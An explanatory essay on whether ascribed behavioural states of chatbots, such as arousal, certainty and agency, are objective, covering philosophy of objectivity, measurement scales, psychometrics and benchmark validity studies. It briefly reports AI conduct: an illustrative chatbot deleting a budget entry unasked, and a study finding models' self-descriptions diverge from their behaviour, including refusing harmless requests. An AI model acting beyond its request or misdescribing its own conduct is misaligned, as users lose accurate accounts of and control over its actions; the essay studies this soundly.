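# Whether the behavioural states of AI systems are fixed facts or depend on the observer

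## What the question asks

A behavioural state of an AI system is a condition, such as arousal, certainty or agency, that people ascribe to the system based on what it does or writes. Researchers and everyday users often make such ascriptions, for example when they describe a chatbot's answer as agitated or certain, or say that the chatbot acted on its own initiative. An ascription has a ground truth if some fact makes it correct or incorrect regardless of what any rater says. A question is determinate if it has exactly one correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. Whether questions about behavioural states are determinate depends on what kind of fact, if any, the words "agitated", "certain" and "agentic" refer to when people apply them to a program.

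Suppose the treasurer of a village fair asks a chatbot to check a budget, and the chatbot replies: "Wait, don't send the budget yet! I think the hall hire is in there twice. I've taken one entry out and I'm going through the rest now." Two readers score the reply from 1 to 7 on three scales. Arousal, or emotional intensity, runs from calm to agitated, whether or not the emotion is pleasant. Certainty runs from hesitant to sure, and agency from passive to self-directed. Ines gives the reply 6 for arousal, 3 for certainty and 6 for agency. Karl gives it 3, 5 and 2.

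Both can defend their scores, though they have read the same 27 words and agree about what the words mean. Ines takes "Wait" and the exclamation mark as alarm, "I think" as a hedge, and the deleted entry as a step that nobody requested. Karl takes "Wait" and the exclamation mark as a colleague's ordinary interjection. He reads "I think" as politeness, since the chatbot deleted the entry anyway, and he considers deleting a duplicate part of checking a budget.

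### How a language model produces text

The chatbot runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that its developers have tuned on a very large body of text. The model works with tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. The computer passes the conversation so far, as a sequence of tokens, through the model's layers, and each layer turns one long list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are the activations. The last layer yields a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token:

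pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. The program then samples one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. If the chatbot can edit files, a surrounding program executes some parts of the output as commands.

The hedge about the hall hire may have depended on a single draw. Suppose that, with the temperature T at 1, only three tokens had any real chance of following "I": "think" with 60 per cent, "believe" with 30 and "know" with 10. The treasurer would then have read "I know the hall hire is in there twice" in one run out of ten, and Ines would hardly have scored that as hesitant. A lower temperature favours the most likely token. At 0.7 the same three scores give about 69, 26 and 5 per cent, and close to zero the program almost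 always writes "think". The activations leading up to the draw are the same whatever the temperature and whichever word is drawn.

### What a score can describe

Ines's score of 3 for certainty could describe the text, the model's disposition to produce such text, or an inner state of the model. People switch between these without noticing, and a good answer about one can be a bad answer about another.

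In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) ran conversations between chatbots and simulated users, and labelled each message by whether its writer represents either party as having a mental state. Their codebook counts an assistant's "I think that's smart" as the assistant presenting itself as having a mind, and the "I think" about the hall hire would probably count too. A coder can apply this label without deciding whether the program thinks. Two trained coders agreed closely on whether a user's message treats the assistant as having a mind, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), though on only 30 messages.

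A disposition is what a thing would do under given conditions, as sugar would dissolve in water. For a language model, it is a distribution over possible replies, which one can estimate by running the same prompt many times. The distribution shifts with the prompt. When Yan and colleagues instructed assistants to put the user's comfort first and go along with the user, the assistants attributed a mind to themselves more often. To describe a disposition, the claim "This model is hesitant" must therefore specify the instructions and subjects it applies to.

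"Inner state" also has more than one sense. In *What does it mean to have a mind?*, the essayist pauldfr distinguishes functional states, which carry information and help to explain what a system does, from conscious states, which it feels like something to be in. pauldfr also describes a thinner, "as-if" way of talking, as when someone says a car doesn't "want" to start. Researchers can look for functional agitation in a model's activations without deciding whether the model feels anything. Text and inner state also need not match. A calm novelist can write a panicking character, and a model can produce that character's lines on request.

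Some people would not separate inner states from dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out dispositionalism, the view that to believe or desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. Narrow versions exclude dispositions to have conscious experiences. If a narrow version is true of certainty, then a complete account of how the model would behave, and of what further states it would enter, leaves nothing more to find out about whether it is certain.

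### Five answers

The question of whether there is a fact of the matter about the reply's arousal has at least five possible answers, and people often conflate some of them in debates.

There may be a fixed fact that is hard to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of a room that feels hot to one person and cold to another, though its temperature is the same for both. On this answer, Ines and Karl are like two people guessing the temperature, and at least one of them is wrong. Such a fact can stay unknown for a long time. *Vagueness*, in the same encyclopedia, mentions murder inquiries that stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that twins have distinct fingerprints, though there was always a fact about who did it.

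The fact may instead be frame-relative, as velocity is. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and at 105 km/h relative to the track. "How fast is she going?" has no answer until somebody names a frame, and then it has exactly one. Arousal might work like this if a score always compares a reply with some baseline. Next to written business correspondence the budget reply is excitable, and next to the way colleagues call across an office it is mild. Ines's 6 and Karl's 3 could then both be true, each relative to its own baseline. (Agency may depend on a frame too, for instance on where one draws the line between the program and its user.)

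Money illustrates the observer-relative answer. The philosopher John Searle based his account of social reality on the difference between intrinsic features, which exist independently of anyone's attitudes, and observer-relative features, which exist only in relation to those attitudes. *The Construction of Social Reality* (Searle 1995) uses the example of a screwdriver. Its mass and chemical composition are intrinsic, but it is a screwdriver only because people use it, make it or regard it as one. *Social Ontology* (Searle 2006) makes the same point about a twenty-dollar bill. The physics and chemistry of the paper do not make it money, and it can be money only if people think it is. The attitudes themselves are not observer-relative, because someone who thinks "this is a twenty-dollar bill" has that thought whatever others believe about it.

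Searle's rough test is whether the feature could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. Screwdrivers and language models would not exist without people, but a screwdriver's mass is still intrinsic. A feature is observer-relative if it consists in people's attitudes, even though people may also have made objects whose features are intrinsic. By that standard, the agitated tone of the budget reply seems observer-relative, since marks on a screen have a tone only for those who read the language. Searle also counts computation as observer-relative, though many who study language models would disagree. If he is right, the voltages in a chip are intrinsic but their status as a language model's activations is not, and a search for ground truth inside the model would still depend on observers.

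Frame-relative facts are easy to confuse with observer-relative facts because physicists use the word "observer" for both a person and a reference frame. Robertson and Prunkl (2023) point out in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?* that an observer in special relativity only labels a reference frame, which is a way of splitting spacetime into space and time. Two rocks would therefore have a velocity relative to each other even in a lifeless universe, but a banknote there would not be money because no one would treat it as money.

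Another possibility is that the matter is vague, as baldness is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle it. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, treats "tall" as "taller than t", with the threshold t left open. If thresholds follow a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a person of 180 cm counts as tall with a probability of one half, and a person of 185 cm with a probability of about 0.84. "Agitated" also has a loose threshold, and it is vague in a second way that Égré describes for words like "intelligent", because usage leaves open which qualities matter and how much each weighs. Ines gives weight to punctuation, while Karl gives weight to the even pace of the sentences that follow. Égré calls such differences permissible disagreement. Epistemicists about vagueness would reject that description. They hold that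 a sharp line exists and that people don't know where it is. On their view, every vague matter is a fixed fact that is hard to know.

The last answer is that there is no fact at all. This position is modelled on W. V. O. Quine's thesis that any language admits indefinitely many rival translation manuals, all equally adequate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the thesis with John Locke's story of a prince and a cobbler who wake with each other's memories. Past use of "same person" fits both the view that they have exchanged bodies and the view that they have exchanged minds, because nobody had needed the phrase for such a case. Likewise, the word "agitated" developed to describe people and animals, and its past use may not settle what it would take for a language model to be agitated inside. Philosophers also often say that there is no fact of the matter about a borderline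 case, but a vague word still has clear cases on either side. Someone who denies that there is any fact about a model's inner agitation denies it for every reply, even an apparently clear case such as a reply of forty exclamation marks.

People who decide too early that a question has no factual answer have no reason to look for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, for example, that one can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds as if it has no definite answer.

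### What disagreement leaves open

It is tempting to reason that since Ines and Karl disagree, arousal must be in the eye of the beholder. The inference fails even before philosophy comes in, because a bare split between raters carries little information about what the raters think. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, trace variation in human ratings to three sources. Raters interpret an item differently, or their attention lapses, or the form makes them choose one option when they find several reasonable. In the paper's model, θ* is the distribution of the views that raters would hold after careful thought, a matrix E introduces errors, and a matrix F describes how raters pick a single option when they would have accepted more than one. The distribution of recorded answers is then

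O = F(Eθ*)

If fifty out of a hundred people answer yes to the question "Is this reply agitated, yes or no?", the result could have several explanations. Fifty people may be convinced that the reply is agitated and the other fifty that it is not. All hundred may find both answers reasonable and choose at random. In an extreme case, all hundred would say yes on reflection, but fifty carelessly answered no. These populations have different θ* but the same O.

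The difference can affect which model is chosen as a judge, meaning a model that scores other models' outputs. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The judge selected by the usual validation method performed 34 per cent worse than the one they selected after allowing for items with more than one reasonable rating. Letting raters mark every option they find reasonable helps distinguish undecided raters from convinced ones.

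Ratings can vary even when one rater scores the same text repeatedly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports an experiment in which judge models scored each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. One rating in five, and often more, differed from the score that the same judge gave most often. This variation came from the random sampling of tokens, not from a change of perspective. Égré cites experiments in which people, too, gave inconsistent answers about whether an elevator is a vehicle, as well as disagreeing with one another.

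Even if Ines and Karl are careful and consistent, and each stands by their original score, all five answers can still explain the gap.

| Answer | How a 6 and a 3 for arousal could come about | What would speak for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fact, hard to know | At least one reader misjudges a quantity that both are estimating | Independent methods converge on one value |
| Frame-relative fact | The readers use different baselines | The scores converge once both readers adopt the same baseline |
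| Observer-relative fact | The readers belong to communities that take such replies differently, or one reader is out of step with a shared community | The state changes when a community's reactions change, with text and model unaltered |
| Vague matter | The reply is a borderline case, and both scores are permissible | Raters agree about extreme replies and waver over middling ones |
| No fact | Neither score has anything to match | Rival scoring schemes fit all the evidence equally well, even for extreme replies |

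None of the evidence in the right-hand column is conclusive. An epistemicist expects raters to waver over middling replies as much as anyone else.

Agreement among observers doesn't show that a fact is independent of them either. Everyone in a shop agrees that a twenty-dollar bill is money, but its being money is still observer-relative. Similarly, the coders who worked with Yan and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.90 about what messages express, but their agreement doesn't make the assistants' inner states any less uncertain.

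### Invariance

A more thorough method is to change the perspective deliberately and see what stays the same. Robert Nozick made this into a theory of objectivity in *Invariances* (2001). According to Colin McGinn's review in The New York Review of Books, Nozick gives three marks of an objective fact: people can get at it from different angles, they can come to agree about it, and it holds independently of their beliefs, desires and observations. Nozick proposes that invariance underlies all three. On his account, an objective fact stays the same under the relevant transformations, and a feature is more objective the more of them it survives.

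The test gives a graded result for the budget reply. The reply has 27 words and one exclamation mark whoever reads it, but these counts do not hold across fresh runs of the model. The model's tendency to write "think" more often than "know" does hold across fresh runs, but might not hold under new instructions. Karl's score of 3 for arousal does not hold when Ines rates the reply instead. Anyone using the test has to specify which changes are relevant, since almost any score would stay the same after an irrelevant one. Which changes are relevant depends on whether the score describes the text, the disposition or an inner state.

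Nozick's leading example comes from special relativity. Observers in relative motion measure different times and distances between the same two events, but they agree on the interval, which is the square root of the squared time minus the squared distance. If two events are 5 years and 3 light-years apart in one frame, the interval is √(25 − 9) = 4. A traveller who moves at six tenths of the speed of light and is present at both events measures 4 years and no distance between them, so the interval is again 4. Nozick concludes that the interval is more objective than the time or the distance alone. McGinn replies that a time measured in a frame is in no way mind-dependent, private or closed to agreement, so it is fully objective by Nozick's own three marks.

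Robertson and Prunkl reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that the relativity disappears once someone specifies the frame, because all observers agree that the events are 5 years apart in that frame. A quantity that depends on a frame may be less fundamental than one that does not, but it represents the facts just as accurately. They extend the argument to entropy, a quantity that limits how much work one can extract from a system. When two gases mix, the entropy rises by nR ln 2, about 5.8 joules per kelvin for one mole of gas, for an experimenter whose equipment can tell the gases apart, because a chance to extract work has been lost. It does not change for an experimenter whose equipment cannot tell them apart. The two values differ because the equipment differs, and neither experimenter could change the value by holding another opinion. This reasoning seems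 right, and it also applies to the budget reply. If arousal is relative to a baseline, that alone does not make it subjective.

Observer-relative facts depend on minds in a way that velocities and entropies do not, but they are not always matters of opinion. Searle separates two senses of "subjective". Money is ontologically subjective because it exists only through people's attitudes, but a claim about it can be epistemically objective, meaning that its truth does not depend on the speaker's feelings or point of view. "That object is a paperweight" and "the moon is beautiful tonight" both state observer-relative features, but only the second is a matter of taste. A person who denies that a genuine twenty-dollar bill is money is mistaken. If the tone of a text works as money does, a lone reader can be mistaken about it too.

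Whether a behavioural state is arbitrary is another separate question. Nothing in nature makes 32 the right number for the freezing point of water, but once the Fahrenheit scale is set, nobody can choose the thermometer's reading. People also choose a frame for a purpose. Someone writing a railway timetable, for example, needs speeds relative to the track. Ines and Karl might agree to score the budget reply against the same chatbot's other replies to people who ask about their accounts. They could have chosen a different comparison, but if most of those other replies open with "Wait" and an exclamation mark, Ines's 6 is too high, and Karl can show this by counting them.

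## What a measurement has to preserve

Counting the chatbot's other replies can show that 6 is too high a score for the budget reply, but not how much more agitation a 6 stands for than a 3, or whether the step from 3 to 6 equals the step from 1 to 4. People still often do arithmetic with such scores, such as averaging them to compare two chatbots. Whether the result is a fact about the chatbots depends on which relationships between the replies the scores preserve.

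### Numbers that mirror relations

The most influential account of what a measurement has to preserve is the representational theory of measurement, which grew out of Patrick Suppes's work in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that, on this view, measuring means mapping things and the relations among them onto numbers and the relations among the numbers. People can observe the relations among the things without numbers, as when they see that one rod extends past another. A mapping that preserves such relations is a scale.

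The psychometrician Denny Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), illustrates the idea with two people, Jane at 1.75 metres and John at 1.85. John is visibly longer, and his number is larger. If the two lie down head to foot, their combined length is 3.60 metres, the sum of their numbers. "Greater than" thus mirrors "longer than", and addition mirrors laying end to end. The same is true in centimetres, since 175 and 185 make 360. But suppose a faulty tape adds 100 centimetres to every reading. Jane then measures 275 and John 285, which still mirrors the order of their lengths. Laid end to end, however, they measure 460, while their separate readings add up to 560, so addition no longer mirrors laying end to end.

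The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens sorted scales in 1946 by the changes they can undergo without losing information about the things measured.

| Scale type | Permitted rescalings | Example | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Code numbers for the language of a reply | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | Order |
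| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Celsius | Order and ratios of differences |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length in metres, temperature in kelvins | Ratios |
| Absolute | None | The number of exclamation marks in a reply | The number itself |

A claim about measured values is meaningful, in the technical sense, if no permitted rescaling changes whether it is true. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails this test for Celsius, because it seems true of 60 and 30 degrees but not of the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 140 and 86. "The rise from 30 to 60 was twice the rise from 15 to 30" passes, because the rises in Fahrenheit are 54 and 27 degrees. The encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* notes that scientists have little interest in a statement that is true on one scale and false on another.

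The rule makes Nozick's invariance test more precise, because it specifies the relevant transformations: the ones that preserve the relations people have actually observed.

### Two judges who agree on the order

Suppose two judge models score three replies for arousal between 0 and 1. Judge A gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and judge B gives them 0.4, 0.55 and 0.6. Both rank the third reply as the most agitated and the first as the least. If chatbot X wrote the first and third replies and chatbot Y wrote the second, X's average score is higher than Y's under judge A (0.55 against 0.4) but lower under judge B (0.5 against 0.55).

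If the scores are ordinal, A's and B's scores are equally good, because an increasing function turns A's into B's. The claim that X's replies average higher is then not meaningful, and there is no fact about the replies that one judge has right and the other has wrong.

If arousal has the structure of an interval scale, the judges really disagree, because permitted rescalings preserve the ratios of gaps between scores. Judge A puts a gap of 0.2 between the first two replies and 0.5 between the last two, so the second gap is two and a half times the first. Judge B's gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the second is a third of the first. Either at least one judge is wrong about the gaps, or the two are scoring different attributes.

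We can't tell from the scores alone which case applies. A judge model would print two decimal places whether or not its scores were on an interval scale, even though the decimals make them look as if they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about surveys. When people rate their agreement from 1 to 7, the step from 5 to 6 may not be the same increase in strength of opinion as the step from 6 to 7.

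Some comparisons between X and Y would hold on an ordinal scale. If every reply from X outranked every reply from Y, X would have the higher average under any increasing rescaling. Researchers can also report how often a random reply from X outranks a random reply from Y, which here is half the time for both judges.

### Whether arousal is a quantity

The physicist Norman Campbell thought that finding out whether an attribute has more structure than an order requires observing more than order. He held that basic measurement requires a way to combine objects, such as laying rods end to end. In the 1930s the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee, which included Campbell, to decide whether psychologists could measure anything, and most of its members concluded that they could not. Borsboom points out that, by their standard, an intelligence test would require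 a way to combine two people who score 100 and 120 into something that scores 220. Nobody knows how to combine people in this way, or how to combine the agitation of two replies.

R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 that no such operation is needed. Their method, conjoint measurement, uses two factors that jointly affect a third thing. To measure arousal, one could write nine versions of a reply by crossing three wordings (calm, brisk and urgent) with three amounts of punctuation (no exclamation mark, one, and three). A rater then only has to judge which of two versions is more agitated. If a version's agitation is the sum of an amount from its wording and an amount from its punctuation, the rater's ordering must obey certain conditions.

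One condition is independence: the ranking of the wordings must be the same whatever the punctuation. Another is double cancellation. Write f(0), f(1) and f(3) for the contributions of the punctuation, and g for that of the wording. Suppose the rater finds one mark with calm wording at least as agitated as no mark with brisk wording, and three marks with brisk wording at least as agitated as one mark with urgent wording. Then

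f(1) + g(calm) ≥ f(0) + g(brisk)

f(3) + g(brisk) ≥ f(1) + g(urgent)

Adding the two lines and cancelling f(1) and g(brisk), which appear on both sides, leaves

f(3) + g(calm) ≥ f(0) + g(urgent)

So the rater must also judge calm wording with three exclamation marks to be at least as agitated as urgent wording with none. This could easily be false. A rater who reads "All fine!!!" as cheerful may well rank it below "Stop now." No additive amounts of agitation would then fit that rater's judgements. If the ordering passes these tests and some more technical ones, wording and punctuation can be put on interval scales, even though the rater never gave a number.

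The psychologist Joel Michell objects that psychologists almost never run tests of this kind. They assume that intelligence or anxiety is a quantity and go straight to scoring it. According to Borsboom, Michell has called this habit a methodological thought disorder and the whole field of psychometrics pathological. His objection is harsh partly because he thinks of numbers as ratios between quantities, and he thinks these ratios exist in the world and are discovered by measurers. An attribute that has only an order has no ratios to discover. Michell (2020) uses this realist view of number to argue against the representational theory itself.

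Stevens avoided the objection by counting any consistent, non-random rule for assigning numbers as measurement and judging scales by their usefulness. Both judges are measuring by this definition, since each follows a rule, but it doesn't settle which chatbot is more agitated on average.

Borsboom replies that carpenters and traders measured things successfully for centuries without any theory of combining operations, and that people measured temperature without being able to add temperatures together. Borsboom also compares the demand for direct tests with logical positivism, whose followers wanted to dismiss untestable statements as meaningless. The historical examples show that one may begin measuring before proving that there is a quantity to measure. But later physics showed that the early users of thermometers were measuring a real quantity, and people who score arousal can't assume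 that the same will happen for them. Michell's objection therefore still applies to anyone who treats averages of arousal scores as established facts. The remedy is also fairly easy to apply with judge models, since they can compare thousands of pairs of replies without fatigue.

### True scores and reliability

Judge models often change their score when they rate the same text again. The oldest statistical treatment of such variation is classical test theory, which splits each observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

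X = T + E

The true score is by definition the expected score, meaning the average over endless independent repetitions of the same test. The error is whatever remains, so it averages zero, again by definition. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

reliability = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

If true scores have a variance of 0.03 across replies and errors have a variance of 0.01, reliability is 0.03/0.04, or 0.75. Reliability limits how strongly a test can correlate with anything else. If one test has a reliability of 0.64 and the other is free of error, their observed scores correlate at only 0.8, the square root of 0.64, even if their true scores correlate perfectly.

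The endless repetitions are hypothetical for human subjects, because people remember their earlier answers, learn and get tired. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, who gave the theory its standard form in 1968, borrowed a thought experiment to deal with this problem. An interviewer asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, erases the question's effects on him, and asks again, repeating this many times. Mr Brown's true score is the proportion of times he answers favourably.

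A language model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers, because each new conversation starts with no memory of the last. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, put each questionnaire item to each model 30 times, each time in a new conversation. For the seven models whose next-token probabilities were available, Contreras also computed the expected score directly by weighting each possible answer by its probability. The result correlated at 0.999 with the average of the 30 runs. A language model's true score, meaning its expected score, is therefore an ordinary fact about the model, the prompt and the temperature setting.

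A true score is not the attribute that the test is meant to measure. Borsboom adapts an example from Lord and Novick. Doctors can only confirm Alzheimer's disease by autopsy, so they diagnose living patients with an imperfect test. Suppose the test is positive for 80 per cent of those who have the disease and 30 per cent of those who don't. If a positive result counts as 1 and a negative one as 0, a patient with the disease has a true score of 0.8 and a patient without it has 0.3, but the attribute the test is meant to measure is whether the patient has the disease.

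A test can also have a true score when it measures no attribute of interest. Borsboom imagines a test that asks whether you would like to be a military leader, gives you a simple arithmetic problem, asks whether you are over six feet tall, and multiplies the total score by the number of letters in your name. Its reliability would probably be high. A judge that scored arousal by counting exclamation marks would be perfectly reliable, but it would give a birthday greeting and a cry for help the same score if they had the same number of exclamation marks. Each wording of a test also has its own true score, so equating arousal with a true score in effect defines arousal by the procedure used to measure it, which is an operational definition.

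### Latent variables and rotation

Latent variable models give the attribute a place of its own in the equations. The basic one is the factor model:

x = Λf + e

Here x lists a reply's scores on several indicators, measured from their averages, and f lists its values on a smaller number of latent variables, or factors. Λ is a table of loadings, which specify how much each indicator rises when a factor rises by one unit, and e contains the errors peculiar to each indicator. Since nobody observes f, one can't check the equation for a single indicator. But the model implies that the indicators correlate only because they share factors, and this one can check. If the factors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the table of variances and covariances among the indicators must be

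Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ contains the error variances.

The trouble is that many different Λ give the same Σ. Let Q be any rotation, that is, a matrix that turns the axes without stretching them, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Then

Λf = (ΛQ)(Qᵀf) and (ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

The rotated loadings ΛQ and the rotated factors Qᵀf fit the data exactly as well as the originals. Suppose someone counts four things in a large set of chatbot replies. The first two counts correlate at 0.5, as do the last two, but neither of the first two correlates with either of the last two. Two analysts could describe this result differently.

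| Indicator | First analyst: arousal | First analyst: agency | Second analyst: liveliness | Second analyst: action over talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclamation marks | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Urgent words | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unrequested edits | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unrequested extra steps | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. For exclamation marks and urgent words, the first analyst gets 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5, and the second gets 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5. For exclamation marks and unrequested edits, the first gets 0 and the second gets 0.25 − 0.25, which is also 0. The second analyst's axes are the first analyst's axes rotated by 45 degrees, so a reply that is one standard deviation above average in arousal and one below in agency is exactly average in liveliness.

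A reply's value on a factor is therefore frame-relative, because it depends on the choice of axes. Analysts usually let software choose a rotation that makes most loadings either large or close to zero, because such factors are easier to name. They can also set certain loadings to zero in advance, based on a theory. Neither method provides evidence that arousal and agency are separate causes and that liveliness is a mixture. An experiment might provide some. If a change to the chatbot's instructions increased both exclamation marks and urgent words but didn't affect the edits and extra steps, there would be a reason beyond convenience to prefer the first analyst's axes.

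The fit of a factor model also cannot answer Michell's question. Borsboom cites a proof by David Bartholomew that a model with five continuous factors implies the same means, variances and covariances as a model with six distinct types. No one could tell from those statistics alone whether people differ in degree on five personality traits or fall into six types. Even random data can fit a model. In a 1978 demonstration, Robert Wood treated the results of people's coin tosses as answers to test items. The results fitted the Rasch model, a latent variable model that its advocates credit with genuine measurement.

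### Whether latent variables exist

Under the realist definition in *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury move. By this definition, whether a judge model validly measures a chatbot's agitation has a determinate answer, and agreement among judges is at most evidence for it.

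Borsboom's main argument for realism is that researchers who use latent variable models estimate people's positions on a latent variable and how large the errors are likely to be. An estimate of someone's position can be wrong only if that person has one. This is a good argument that researchers who use these statistical terms are committed to assuming that such positions exist. But as Borsboom acknowledges, it doesn't show that any particular latent variable exists. A factor model can fit a set of intelligence tests even if no general intelligence causes the scores.

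The choice of model also depends on the direction of causation. In the usual psychological model, called reflective, dominance causes people to agree with statements such as "I would make a good military leader". In a formative model, the measured variables determine the attribute. Sociologists compute socioeconomic status from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise changes someone's status, not the reverse. This model doesn't require status to exist apart from its components. Borsboom (2006) makes the same point about principal component analysis, a common way of compressing many scores into a few. The components are computed from the scores, so the components cannot cause the scores.

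In the budget reply, an agitated tone seems formative, because "Wait" and the exclamation mark are part of what makes it agitated. A functional state inside the model would be reflective, because it would have to help cause "Wait" and the exclamation mark. The same scores might therefore summarise the tone well but measure the inner state badly, or not at all.

Constructivists hold that a latent variable need not exist outside the researcher's model, as long as the model fits the observations. Sijtsma (2006), in *Psychometrics in Psychological Research*, argued against Borsboom that latent variables are summaries of interesting properties of the data. A possible answer, from Borsboom's earlier work, is that some models with one latent variable fit exactly as well as others with two correlated ones. If "the model is true" only means that it fits, then both models are true, and a researcher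 could estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming there is only one. A constructivist can accept this, having never believed that the variables in either model exist, but then has little reason to call a score a mistaken estimate of someone's real position.

Even if a latent variable is real, it may not act within any individual. Most latent variable models are fitted to differences between people, and Borsboom holds that a latent variable can cause such differences without playing any causal role within a single person. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued instead that any latent variable that is a cause must be a cause within the individual. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits this argument with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind such models are. If Borsboom's original position is right, a factor extracted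 from differences among 25 chatbots need not correspond to anything at work inside any one of them.

The dominant tradition in psychology starts with evidence and postpones the question of whether an attribute exists. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in 1955 for attributes that no single observation can settle. A construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it with other constructs and with observations. Researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores match the network's predictions. For example, a chatbot's arousal score should rise when users report emergencies. It should also correlate with other measures of arousal (convergent validity), and more strongly than with measures of other constructs, such as certainty (discriminant validity). Borsboom complains that psychology has no such network, only a "nomological sketchwork"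 of loosely defined notions that is compatible with too many interpretations. The complaint applies at least as much to chatbots, because people are still proposing the constructs.

### Construct validity in tests of language models

Researchers who build tests for language models often skip this work. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most of the papers (78 per cent) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested notions such as harmlessness. About 53 per cent presented some evidence of construct validity, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers agreed only moderately, with an average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond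 chance, of 0.52 on 46 papers that two of them coded.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate models' abilities from their scores statistically. The study used the results of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task, including detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. An earlier study had interpreted a similar factor as an artificial general ability. Kearns suspected that the factor mostly reflected the models' size, meaning their number of adjustable parameters, which people can look up.

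Kearns's "structured capabilities model" makes two changes. It lets size influence the factors, and it replaces each score B with a logistic transformation based on log((B − c)/(1 − B)), where c is the score expected from guessing. With both changes, no single factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. Kearns takes this as evidence that the general factor was an illusion created by size. But transforming the scores without including size already gave shares of 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The transformation is increasing, so it preserves the order of the models on every task. The general factor's apparent dominance therefore depends on treating the distances between scores as meaningful, as the comparison of averages did for judges A and B.

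Other evidence for the structured model is mixed. Adding size improved two indices that weigh fit against complexity, but made the absolute fit slightly worse. When Kearns withheld one task at a time and predicted the results on it, the structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for one based on principal components. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

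Contreras tested behavioural traits more directly, by asking whether models behave as they describe themselves. Earlier researchers had given models personality questionnaires written for people and found that the answers predicted behaviour poorly, possibly because the questions used human vocabulary. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about habits typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. The answers of 25 models yielded five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire scored very well on internal checks. Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability, was at least 0.93 for every factor, and the factors were almost the same when Contreras analysed the two halves of the runs separately.

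Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts. A panel of three judge models rated them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Across the 25 models, the ratings by people and by judges correlated at 0.51 on average. The self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them doesn't explain the low correlation with the self-reports.

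| Trait | People and judges | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Deference | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Guardedness | 0.63 | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Boldness | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Guardedness is the most striking case because people and judges agree best about it, yet the self-reports don't track it at all. Verbosity is a partial exception, since self-reports correlate with the human ratings at 0.40, or 0.71 after a correction for unreliability. But with only 25 models, the uncorrected figure is compatible with zero, and models that describe themselves as wordy hardly write more words (a correlation of 0.12).

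The guardedness items are valid by Borsboom and colleagues' definition only if differences in guardedness cause the differences in the answers, and these results are strong evidence against that. The answers are so consistent that something stable must produce them. Contreras suggests that developers train models to present themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match the description. The answers may also reflect how models respond to the questionnaire format, since direct statements and short scenarios about the same habits ranked the models in unrelated orders.

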